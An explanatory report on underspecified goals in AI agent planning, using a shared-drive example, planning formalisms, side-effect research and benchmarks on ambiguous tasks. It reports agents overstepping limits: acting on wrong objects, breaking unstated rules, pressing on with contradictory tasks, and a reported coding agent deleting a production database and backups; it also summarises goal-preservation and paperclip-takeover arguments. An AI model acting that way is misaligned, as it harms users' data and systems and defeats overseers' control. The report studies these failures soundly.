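# Underspecified goals in AI agent planning, and whether a planner can discover what its goal should be

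## What a planner is given and what it returns

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner is a procedure that takes a model of the world, a starting state and a goal, and returns actions expected to achieve the goal. Researchers have built planners for robots, spacecraft, factories and freight, and language models now do the same kind of work. An agent is a system that both plans and acts, and its user is the person or organisation it works for.

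Most planning research is about how to find a plan and how quickly, and less of it is about where the goal comes from. Users usually leave some conditions out of their requests, so the stated goal, which the planner receives, can differ from the intended goal, which is everything the user wants achieved, including the unsaid conditions. A stated goal is underspecified if it fits several outcomes that the user would not regard as equally good. Whether a planner could discover and repair an underspecified goal depends on what the planner is given and how its search uses that input.

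Suppose a company tells an agent to "free up space on the shared drive by Friday". A programmer or the agent's own language model turns this instruction into a condition that a program can test, in this case that at least 200 GB is free. The agent can delete old files, move them to archive storage, or inspect folders.

### A planning problem written out

Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, define a classical planning problem as a triple (Σ, s₀, S_g). The model Σ consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from performing action a in state s. The starting state is s₀, and S_g is the set of goal states. Problems of realistic size have too many goal states to list, so in practice a formula g specifies them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects,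 which state what the action changes. Everything else stays the same.

A plan π is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if and only if every action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the last state is a goal state, that is, if γ(s₀, π) ∈ S_g. Actions may also have costs, and a solution is optimal if no other solution has a lower total cost.

Here is the shared drive with three folders on it.

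```
State
  free       free space on the drive, in GB
  room       free space in the archive, in GB
  place(f)   where folder f is: drive, archive or gone
  seen(f)    whether the agent has inspected f

Start
  free = 80, room = 150
  Projects (90 GB), Video (70 GB), Exports (40 GB),
  all on the drive, none inspected

Actions
  delete(f)    needs  place(f) = drive
               does   place(f) ← gone
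                      free ← free + size(f)
  archive(f)   needs  place(f) = drive, room ≥ size(f)
               does   place(f) ← archive
                      free ← free + size(f)
                      room ← room − size(f)
  inspect(f)   needs  place(f) = drive
               does   seen(f) ← true

Goal
  free ≥ 200
```

The drive needs another 120 GB, and no single folder is that large. Projects and Video total 160 GB, and Projects and Exports total 130 GB, but Video and Exports total only 110 GB. The shortest plans therefore have two steps, such as delete(Projects) followed by delete(Video), or archive(Projects) followed by archive(Exports). Counting different orders separately, there are fourteen such plans, which lead to seven different final states. If every action has the same cost, all fourteen are optimal. If archiving costs more than deleting, which is plausible because copying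 takes time, only the plans that delete both folders are optimal.

The encoding omits Friday because the classical model does not represent clock time. None of the fourteen plans includes inspect(f). Inspecting a folder frees no space, so a planner that minimises cost will delete a folder without inspecting it.

The textbook chapter *State-Space Planning* describes forward search, which is about the simplest planner there is. It keeps a current state s and a plan π, initially empty, and repeats a loop. If s satisfies the goal formula g, it returns π. Otherwise it collects the actions whose preconditions hold in s and reports failure if there are none. It chooses one of these actions, adds it to π, and replaces s with the state the action leads to. On the shared drive, the loop might choose delete(Projects), which brings free space to 170 GB, then delete(Exports), which brings it to 210 GB,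 and then stop. The loop uses g only to test whether to return the plan, and never changes it. The proof that the procedure is sound establishes that every plan it returns reaches g, but doesn't address whether g was worth reaching.

### Goals that the search does produce

A final goal is one that somebody holds for its own sake, and a derived goal is one adopted because it serves another goal. Planners routinely generate many derived goals as they search.

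Backward search, described in the same chapter, starts from the goal and works out what must be true just before the last action. If the goal is free ≥ 200 and the last action is archive(Projects), then before that action the drive must have at least 110 GB free, Projects must still be on it, and the archive must have room for 90 GB. Those conditions become the new goal. If the action before that is archive(Exports), the conditions become at least 70 GB free, both folders on the drive, and room for 130 GB in the archive. The starting state satisfies all of them, so the plan is complete.

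Here the variable g changes at every step, but the original goal stays the same. The planner rewrites only a working copy, and each new version is a condition from which the actions already chosen lead to the original goal. A plan must still achieve that goal to count as a solution.

STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, gave planning much of its vocabulary (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970). It took its search strategy from an earlier program, GPS, and used a theorem prover by Cordell Green to check whether conditions held. Each action had preconditions, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Each node of the search kept a description of the world separate from a list of goals. The main goal always came last in that list, after the preconditions of useful actions.

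In the worked example, STRIPS is given a robot at place a, object B at b and object C at c. The goal is that B should be at k and C should not be at c. STRIPS finds a plan in three steps: go to c, push C to b, and push B from b to k. The goal didn't specify where C should go, and the search put it at b because the robot had to be there anyway for the next push. If somebody had wanted C elsewhere, the program could not have discovered that.

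A goal that a planner derives can look thoughtful. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up to tape. Their remedy was a constraint called dont-disturb, which forbids a plan from making a given condition false if it was true before. For files, the condition is that each one either still exists or has a copy on tape. Before adding the deletion of paper.tex to its plan, the planner checks it against the constraint and finds that the two conflict unless the file is on tape. It can then either drop the deletion or adopt "paper.tex is on tape" as a new subgoal and make the backup first.

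So the planner adds the backup without being asked, but it does so because of a constraint that a person wrote. Without that constraint, the same planner deletes the file.

In the shared drive example, free ≥ 200 is the final goal for the planner but almost certainly a derived one for the company, which may want the space because a team has new footage to store next week. A larger drive might serve that purpose better than any of the fourteen plans. The planner only looks for ways to achieve the goal it received, so it does not consider why the company wants the space.

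### Scores instead of conditions

A planner that is given a scale of better and worse outcomes can outperform one that is given a yes-or-no goal, but the scale, like the goal, is an input.

Since 1998, planning researchers have written many of their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released that year. PDDL splits a problem into a domain description, which holds the actions, and a problem description, which holds the objects, the starting state and the goal, so one domain can serve many problems. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the version made for the 2002 planning competition. That version added durations, a settled treatment of numbers (which a condition like free ≥ 200 requires) and the plan metric, a quantity for the planner to minimise or maximise. The metric is written in the problem description, next to the goal.

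A metric can refer only to quantities that the model tracks. In one example, vehicles drive between cities, and the metric to be minimised is twice the car's fuel use plus the truck's. No action in that model updates a count of distance, so a modeller who wanted to minimise distance instead would first have to change the domain to track it.

A metric can also leave a planning problem with no best plan. Fox and Long consider a metric that rewards fuel left in the tank, in a domain with a refuelling action. A planner can then raise its score by refuelling even when this does nothing to get the vehicles to their destinations, and if the model puts no limit on the tank, the score can rise without end. No algorithm can decide in general whether a problem with a metric has this defect, even though the defect is purely formal and much easier to define than a mismatch between the objective and what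 somebody wanted.

If the score for the shared drive is the amount of free space, the maximum is 280 GB, reached when all three folders are gone from the drive. The folders total 200 GB and the archive holds 150 GB, so every optimal plan deletes something. A more careful score might stop counting free space at 200 GB and subtract a penalty for each gigabyte deleted. The best outcome then has Projects and Exports in the archive and nothing deleted. This improvement came from the person who thought of the penalty. If the finance team opens Exports every morning, the new score still doesn't account for that, because the model has no variable for who uses which folder.

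The same holds for a Markov decision process, the usual model when the effects of actions are uncertain. The input there is a reward function R, and the planner looks for a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected total reward:

E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The planner chooses the policy π that maximises reward, and the reward function R stays fixed throughout. A utility or reward function can rank outcomes that a plain goal treats as equivalent. Weld and Etzioni declined to use one because of the computation required, since in the worst case the agent has to compare every possible plan. Such a function also takes more work to write, because its writer must supply weights as well as conditions.

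### A goal in a sentence

Language models can now act as planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several models the same PDDL files that a classical planner receives, for 360 new tasks in eight domains, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner in the comparison solved 234, and GPT-3.5, a few years older, solved none. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a system in which GPT-5.4 plans by way of PDDL. It solved every task in three of the four test sets tried from PlanBench, a standard benchmark. Stronger models have appeared since. In both experiments the benchmark supplied the goal, so the improvement was in the search for a plan.

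One part of the first experiment bears indirectly on goals. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the files with a random string. This did not affect the classical planners, since they define "delete" only by its listed preconditions and effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 solved tasks to 231, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. The language models had been using the meanings of the words to help them find plans. Similar knowledge, such as that deletion is hard to undo or that a folder called Exports probably has readers, could help a model guess what a user had in mind, but the experiment did not test that.

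An agent that reads "free up space on the shared drive by Friday" can draw on such knowledge and can also reply in words. Suppose it asks whether Exports can go, and the company answers that Exports must stay on the drive. The goal is now free ≥ 200 and place(Exports) = drive. Six of the fourteen shortest plans still meet it, and all six delete a folder, because Projects and Video together are too big for the archive. The company's answer has ruled out the only outcome in which nothing was lost. The company may not have realised this, and a good assistant would point it out. The planner worked as it did before, with a different input, and the new condition in that input came from the company.

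A language model has no separate variable g for the goal. It interprets the request, searches for a plan and words a question in one stream of text, so the planner and the goal are distinct only in their roles. This weakens the claim that search leaves the goal unchanged. The claim holds for each stretch of reasoning that looks for means to a given condition, but the agent as a whole may well change the condition between stretches. Ghallab and colleagues allow for this in their picture of an acting system, which receives objectives from outside and may revise its goals as it acts. They treat "goal reasoning" as a function separate from planning and cover it in about a page of their roughly 600-page book.

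### When the same people wrote the model and the goal

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) gives a reasonable explanation for neglect on that scale. For most of the field's history, people built planning problems by hand and developed the model and the goal together, so the two fitted each other. The goal specified which parts of the modelled world should change, and the model often contained only the effects that mattered for the goal. The STRIPS example has one robot, two objects and four places. It has no predicate for "fragile" and no colleague who needs C. If the final position of C had mattered, whoever wrote the goal could have added a clause about it in the same sitting.

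Klassen and colleagues point out that planning competition benchmarks treat the goal as a complete specification of what anyone wants from the modelled state. The 360 tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the classical planners are based on a 2023 competition, so its score doesn't measure how it would handle an incomplete goal. Weld and Etzioni's paper, subtitled "a call to arms", was an early exception to the practice of treating goals as complete.

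The fit breaks down when the model comes from somewhere else. Klassen and colleagues had in mind models that a program learns from data. A person who did not build the model may not know which variables it contains, and may never have thought about the vase in the robot's path. Untrained users may also expect the system to interpret their goals with common sense, especially if software turns their sentences into goals. The company's agent closely fits this description. Its model comes from the file system, with thousands of folders instead of three, and its goal comes from someone who typed one line.

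A detailed model does at least let a planner limit side effects, which Klassen and colleagues define as any changes in the real world that the plan causes and the goal did not explicitly prescribe. One algorithm they describe minimises the number of variables a plan changes, but they note that it does not try to distinguish bad side effects from harmless ones. In the shared drive example, deleting two folders changes three variables: free space and the locations of the two folders. Archiving them also changes a fourth, the space left in the archive, so the algorithm would choose deletion.

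## What it means for a goal to be underspecified

Deleting two folders may be exactly what the company wanted. Nobody can tell from its request, because several intended goals are consistent with "free up space on the shared drive by Friday". Here are three of them:

- Goal A: at least 200 GB is free, and nothing else matters.
- Goal B: at least 200 GB is free, and every folder still exists somewhere.
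- Goal C: at least 200 GB is free, and Exports is still on the drive.

| Plan | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive Projects and Exports | achieved | achieved | not achieved |
| Archive Projects, delete Video | achieved | not achieved | achieved |
| Delete Projects and Exports | achieved | not achieved | not achieved |

All three plans reach free ≥ 200, so a planner may return any of them. No plan achieves both goal B and goal C, because keeping Exports on the drive means removing one of the other folders.

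This suggests a definition. Let H(g) be the set of goals that the user might intend, given the stated goal g and whatever else the agent knows. For each goal h in that set, let Best(h) be the plans that are best if h is what the user wants. The stated goal is underspecified if no plan is best under every candidate:

⋂ Best(h) = ∅, taken over all h in H(g)

This is the earlier definition seen from the side of an agent that doesn't know which outcome the user prefers.

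Some vagueness is harmless. If goals A and B were the only candidates and every action cost the same, archiving Projects and Exports would be best under both, and the agent could go ahead without knowing which goal the company meant. Similarly, *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a set of design principles for agents, calls for an agent to confirm the user's goal, context and constraints "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome".

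*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, calling a request underspecified if the request and its context together do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. That seems too strict, since it doesn't matter whether Projects or Exports is moved to the archive first. But the paper is right to include the context. If the agent finds a note from the finance team that Exports must stay where it is, the note rules out goals A and B and makes the request less underspecified.

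The weak point of any such definition is the set H(g), which has to contain only goals that this user might plausibly have. If it included every conceivable goal, such as having the folders leave in alphabetical order, every request would be underspecified and the word would be useless. Judging which goals are plausible takes knowledge of people that a planning problem doesn't contain. The definition also ignores how likely each candidate is and how bad a wrong guess would be, and an agent has to weigh both before it decides whether to go ahead.

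### Wrong goals, impossible goals and missing facts

Researchers use the neighbouring terms loosely. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. They define a stated goal as misaligned with the true one if some sequence of actions achieves the stated goal but not the true one, and they call such goals "misspecified". In this report's terms, the customer's goal is underspecified, because paying by card at the end of the month is one way of paying the rent and the intended goal was therefore among the candidates.

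When a goal is misspecified, the intended goal is not among the literal readings of the instruction. Suppose someone mixes up two folder names and writes "delete Video" when they mean Exports. The instruction is definite, and every literal reading of it deletes the footage in Video. Choosing more carefully among those readings won't help, and the agent would have to doubt the words themselves. The boundary between underspecified and misspecified goals is not sharp, since an agent that allows for such slips has put the intended goal back among its candidates.

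Contradictory instructions leave no candidate goals. "Free 200 GB and leave all three folders where they are" describes no reachable state, and a classical planner would report failure. Language-model agents recognise such problems less dependably. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 30 ambiguous computer tasks and 30 contradictory or impossible ones. One ambiguous task asked the agent to run "a script" to tidy a directory that held two scripts, one of which deleted everything. One contradictory task was to protect confidential files by giving all users full access to them. According to a judging model, agents pressed on blindly in 74.0% of the ambiguous tasks and 87.4% of the contradictory or impossible ones. These rates don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably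 produced the behaviour. The results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

An underspecified goal is also different from ignorance of the world. The company might give the agent a complete goal, such as having 200 GB free without losing any folder that isn't copied elsewhere. The agent may not know whether anybody has backed up Video, but it can find out by looking. As a rough test, the goal is underspecified if the agent would still be unsure which plan is best if it knew every fact about the drive.

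In practice the two kinds of gap occur together. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) deals with a robot that receives a vague instruction in a place it has never seen. The formal model treats both the state of the room and the set of goal states as hidden, and the robot estimates them from the instruction and its camera images. In the shared drive example, the agent can use a log of who opens which folder to learn about both the drive and what the company wants. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted what was missing when agents failed on 33 tasks into four categories, which were goal, constraint, input and context. Only the first two are gaps in the goal as defined here.

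### Where the gap comes from

A stated goal can fall short for at least three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The user may have a complete goal but state only part of it. For example, the manager knows that finance opens Exports every morning but forgets to mention it. In that case, one candidate in H(g) is the right one, and the agent could find it by inference or by asking.

The user may not have formed the goal yet. Perhaps the manager has never considered whether the old projects are worth keeping, and won't know until somebody lists what is in them. In that case, there is no true answer yet to the question of which goal the manager meant.

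A goal can also start out right and become wrong when circumstances change. For example, 200 GB was enough on Monday, but on Wednesday the new footage turns out to be twice as large. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) reviews work on goals that change, including "goal-driven autonomy", in which an agent generates and modifies goals as events unfold. In oversubscription planning, a related approach, the planner chooses which of several goal conditions to satisfy when it doesn't have the resources to satisfy them all. Someone has to list those conditions beforehand, so the planner can drop a goal but can't add a new one.

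### Six reasons for leaving something out

Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which people write incomplete goals for a planner.

1. The writer doesn't realise that a side effect can happen, as with the vase in the robot's path.
2. The writer understands the world and the model but not how they correspond. The model may have a predicate called "small", and the writer may be wrong about how small an object must be for it to apply. This can produce a wrong goal as well as an incomplete one.
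3. The writer doesn't know which variables the model has. The company's agent might track when somebody last opened each folder, but a manager who doesn't know this can't use it in a goal.
4. The model has no variable for the harm. The writer may foresee the harm and still have no direct way to rule it out.
5. The model is wrong about what actions do and shows the harm as impossible, so the writer doesn't bother to exclude it. A fuller goal might not help, because the planner would still expect its plan to be harmless.
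6. The writer expects the system to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

The second and third situations concern people who write in the planner's vocabulary. A manager who types a sentence never sees that vocabulary, but the software that translates the sentence into a formal condition can make the same mistakes. The expectation of common sense probably matters more now than in 2022, because people who chat with a fluent agent have more reason to expect it. D'Oro and colleagues add that users may not know that the task needs an unambiguous statement or what the agent can do, or may run into the ambiguity of ordinary language.

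All these explanations assume that the person has a goal but conveys it badly, so they don't cover the manager who hasn't decided what to do about the old projects.

People can only write down the requirements they think of, and putting them all into one prompt can make a model perform worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports an experiment with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Language models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse after a model update. Performance fell when every requirement was included in one prompt, because the models had trouble following long and complicated instructions. The drop may be smaller with newer models.

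### A truck that leaks oil

A general rule about what not to disturb can help a planner deal with an incomplete goal. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) tests three such rules. Its main example is a grid with a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck's goal is to reach a factory, but the truck leaks oil, and the animals can't enter cells with oil on them. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

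An ordinary planner sends the truck straight to the factory. This changes 17 facts that the goal didn't mention and cuts the animals off from all three of their destinations.

One rule is to change as few facts as possible, which favoured deletion in the shared drive example. After the truck arrives, the planner adds a penalty of 1 for each fact in the model that has changed and wasn't part of the goal. The plan with the lowest penalty changes 13 facts instead of 17 but still blocks all three destinations. Every oily cell counts the same, whether or not it lies on the beaver's only way to the tree.

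A better rule is to keep other agents' goals within reach. The planner receives a list of pairs, each consisting of an agent i and a goal G that the agent might have, with a weight w for each pair. It then looks for the plan π with the lowest score:

score(π) = Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer reach G after π]

The bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. To evaluate it, the planner saves a copy of the state in which the truck has arrived, plans each animal's journey from there, and adds a penalty equal to the weight of each goal it can't reach. The resulting plan has the truck clean some cells on its way and blocks one destination instead of three. Planning took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan.

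The remaining rule protects the routes the animals had in mind, so they don't have to find new ones. It saved two of the three routes.

Klassen and colleagues tested the rules on twelve problems in all. The rule of protecting goals left no goals blocked in the other eleven. The rule of changing few facts sometimes worked too, but in one floor-tiling problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

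If the weights are the probabilities that the next agent to act will have each goal, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to get in that agent's way. The truck's planner can therefore hedge across many possible goals without finding out which one is real. But somebody has to supply the list of goals, and in these experiments the researchers wrote it by hand. Suppose the list for the shared drive includes only two goals: finance can open Exports, and somebody can still retrieve the old projects. The only way to score zero is then to archive Projects and delete Video. Although the rule is meant to prevent harm, a planner following it would destroy the footage because nobody listed a use for it.

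All three rules fail if the model can't represent the harm. If the truck's model contains no facts about oil, the straight route appears to leave every cell unchanged, and the animals' routes, which the planner works out in the same model, all appear to be open. The planner reports no harm, and a person who knows about the leak can't add "no oil" to the goal. Planners handle prohibitions well once somebody has stated them. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a search that learns which states inevitably lead to a forbidden condition, but that condition is still a formula over the model's variables. A richer model helps, though *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) argues that every model of a complex real setting leaves something out, whether a person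 or a machine built it.

A planner can partly get round this by showing the user several different plans. A user who knows that the truck leaks may choose a harmless plan, even though the model doesn't include oil. Klassen and colleagues point out that users can't always spare the effort this takes.

An agent built on a language model has words for oil and almost any other harm, but experiments are needed to show whether it considers those harms before it acts.

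### Taking one piece of the task away

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 48 practical computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting directory permissions, in seven versions each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. The context means the files, sources and tools the agent needs, so a gap in it is closer to ignorance of the world than to a gap in the goal.

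In one task, the complete request is to count the lines of a file and submit the number. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is for a "suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal includes the file's location and some access rules but doesn't specify what to produce.

Huang and colleagues ran five models, two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by assembling its context and carrying out its tool calls. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 per version. A run counts as complete if the agent did the original task, compliant if it broke none of the original constraints, and successful if it was both.

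| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
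| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Gaps in the goal and gaps in the constraints produced very different failures. Most agents without a clear goal broke no rules but didn't finish. When the constraints were unstated, agents finished slightly more often than they did with full information, but every run that finished had broken a rule, which a check for completion alone would have missed.

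The scoring makes the agents' behaviour look worse than it was. The evaluators marked every version against the complete task, including rules the agents had never received. The agents' questions also got no reply, so an agent that sensibly asked what to produce and then waited was counted as not having finished. In other benchmarks, agents do get answers to their questions.

The 0.0% needs careful interpretation because, in the meeting task at least, the request encouraged the agent to break a rule that it left unstated. The complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the packet tool includes a warning that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warning, and it instructs the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". A new employee with the same instructions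 might well have opened the packet. The result is good evidence that the agents didn't work out the hidden rules for themselves, but much weaker evidence of how they treat private material when nobody has encouraged them to look at it.

Agents rarely asked for information even when they had no goal at all, which is harder to explain away. They asked in fewer than a third of those runs. In one combination that Huang and colleagues examined closely, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended without a violation and without a result. The agent asked for information in 55 of them and stopped without asking in the other 57.

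Huang and colleagues also estimated how much success rates would have improved if agents' questions had been answered. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the average result for the same model, harness and task under full information. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few agents asked. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the answer would supply everything missing, and it ignores violations that came before the question.

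Success on complete tasks poorly predicted success on incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but the lowest average rates across the six incomplete versions. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

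### Acting on the wrong object

An agent that fails to schedule a meeting does little damage, but in 2026 a coding agent at a company called PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups during a task that concerned only a test environment. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, which covers routine software operations such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts.

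The benchmark has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Ji and colleagues wrote one fully explicit instruction for each family, then varied three things about it. They used four levels of clarity about what to do, four levels of certainty about which object to do it to (from a unique name down to phrases like "the old one"), and two levels of "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread. That gives 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, so differences in behaviour must come from the wording. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had touched a wrong object or gone further than the task required.

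Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses, with human confirmation switched off. Depending on the combination, agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. They did the right thing and nothing more in 15.5% to 36.8% of all runs.

Vagueness about the object reduced correctness the most. When the instruction identified the object uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. At the vaguest level, 8.6% were fully correct, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong object. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate from what they found nearby and acted on it. Vagueness about the action mattered less, and the share of correct runs fell from 50.9% to 29.4%.

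Blast radius had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have hit a shared or live system. The candidates in H(g) are the same in both cases, but a wrong guess does more harm in the second, so a careful agent should have acted noticeably less often there.

The tests are harsher than normal use in some ways. Many companies require confirmation for such actions, and a human operator would know things about the organisation that help identify "the old one". Each task also has a single correct action, so the scoring may occasionally penalise a defensible alternative. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Codex model, were not the strongest available.

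How often agents asked the user questions depended mostly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The harness also had an effect, since the same Codex model asked three times as often in its maker's harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the maker's harness has an explicit tool for asking questions.

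The agents asked questions steadily more often as the object became vaguer, but not as the action became vaguer or the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. If three branches match "the old one", the agent can list them and ask which one the user means, whereas high stakes give it a reason for caution but no particular missing fact to ask about. The figures from Huang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their agents asked most often when the request left out the deliverable and least often when it left out a rule, because the task still looked complete without the rule.

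## The argument that planning cannot supply its own goal

When a goal is underspecified, more planning might seem to help. The agent could predict the consequences of all fourteen shortest plans in greater detail and hope that the right goal becomes obvious. There is an argument that this can't work, at least for final goals. It has six premises:

1. A planner ranks plans by a goal that it receives.
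2. To prefer one goal to another, it needs a standard.
3. The standard must be its present goal, a further goal, or the facts alone.
4. If it judges by its present goal, it will keep that goal.
5. If it judges by a further goal, that goal must also have come from outside the planning.
6. The facts alone set no standard.

Planning therefore cannot discover its own final goal. That goal must come from outside the planning, whether from a user's instruction, a programmer's code, the training of a language model or any other source.

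### Comparing two goals

The first premise holds for any planner's search. A language model may change its goal between stretches of reasoning, but something still has to guide the change.

Suppose the agent compares two goals for the shared drive: free ≥ 200, and free ≥ 200 with every folder still in existence. Fourteen shortest plans achieve the first goal and two achieve the second. These counts don't show which goal is better. An agent that prefers easy goals would choose the first and an agent that prefers safe ones would choose the second, but either preference is a standard the agent had before it made the comparison.

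A goal can change without any standard for judging goals. A bug could change a target of 200 to 20, or the agent could pick a goal at random. The agent would have a new goal, but it wouldn't have discovered what its goal should be. Several objections to the argument show only that goals can change, which is much easier to show than that planning can find a better goal.

An agent can use logical consistency to work out that a request contradicts itself, as when the company wants 200 GB free and no folder moved. But consistency doesn't settle which half of the request to drop, so the third premise doesn't need to include it as a fourth standard. Aristotle describes the same situation in human deliberation in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that people who need money give up the search when they find they can't get it. A classical planner also gives up when it finds that it can't reach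 its goal.

### Judging by the present goal

Suppose the agent can rewrite its own goal, and its model includes this as one more action. The table shows the result of each of three possible rewrites if the agent then took the shortest plan.

| New goal | What the agent then does | Free space | Meets free ≥ 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| free ≥ 150 | removes Projects or Video | 170 or 150 GB | no |
| All three folders stay on the drive | removes nothing | 80 GB | no |
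| free ≥ 200 and every folder still exists | archives Projects and Exports | 210 GB | yes |

An agent that judges by free ≥ 200 will reject the first two rewrites because they lead to failure. The third is acceptable but unnecessary, since the agent can reach 200 GB without it. A planner that minimises steps would leave it out, because rewriting the goal takes a step.

The fourth premise is therefore slightly too strong. The present goal allows some alternatives, but it gives the agent no reason to adopt one. This is still a problem for underspecified goals, because repairing such a goal usually means adding a condition, and by the agent's present standard the goal is no better or worse with that condition.

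The same holds for scores. Let U be the agent's present score and V a possible replacement, and let π_U and π_V be the plans that score highest under each. Then

U(π_U) ≥ U(π_V)

because π_U is by definition the plan with the highest U. By its present score, the agent never gains from a switch. This assumes that the agent really finds the best plan, and that its goal affects the world only through the plan it chooses. The second assumption can fail. If the IT department gave archive space only to agents whose goals forbid deletion, the agent would have a reason to adopt such a goal. But that reason would come from free ≥ 200, which the extra archive space helps it reach.

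This reasoning is prominent in debates about advanced AI. Totschnig (2020) calls it "the finality argument" in *Fully Autonomous AI* and finds it in the work of Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. In Bostrom's well-known scenario, people give an AI the final goal of producing paper clips. The AI improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, keeps its goal throughout, and converts the universe into paper clips. The same reasoning is also grounds for some hope, since an AI whose final goal was to serve humanity would keep that goal too.

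In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. For example, once the agent has dropped the goal free ≥ 200, it doesn't fail by its own standards if it stops at 150 GB.

A planner that considers rewriting its goal still has the old goal, so it will rank the rewrite by the old one. Rationality may well allow an agent to drop a goal, but that gives the agent no reason to adopt any particular replacement.

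### Judging by a further goal

Suppose the company wants the space for next week's footage. An agent whose goal is "the new footage fits" can use it to judge whether free ≥ 200 is enough, and can raise the figure if the footage is larger than expected. People often improve their goals this way.

But the goal of fitting the footage also needs a source. The company may want the footage to finish a film, and the film to fulfil a contract. However far back the agent follows this chain, it ends at something the agent didn't reach by planning. A chain that loops, with films made for money and money spent on films, doesn't help, because nothing in the loop shows that any of it is worth pursuing. Aristotle also thought that deliberation has to stop somewhere, since otherwise it would go on for ever.

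The chain can end in a standard the agent acquired in training instead of the user's instruction. Training may have left a language model inclined to protect people's work, so that it adds "and every folder still exists" to its goal without being asked. The fifth premise holds because the agent had this standard before the task began, even though it looks to the company as if the agent found a better goal by itself. The premise still leaves a lot of room for useful behaviour.

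### Judging by the facts alone

David Hume made the classic case for the last premise in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that people use reason to trace relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to find causes and effects. Neither use, he said, moves anybody to act. A merchant adds up an account to learn what he can pay, and the arithmetic matters to him only because he wants to settle his debts. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another matters only to someone who cares about one of them. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" include calm desires such as kindness to children.

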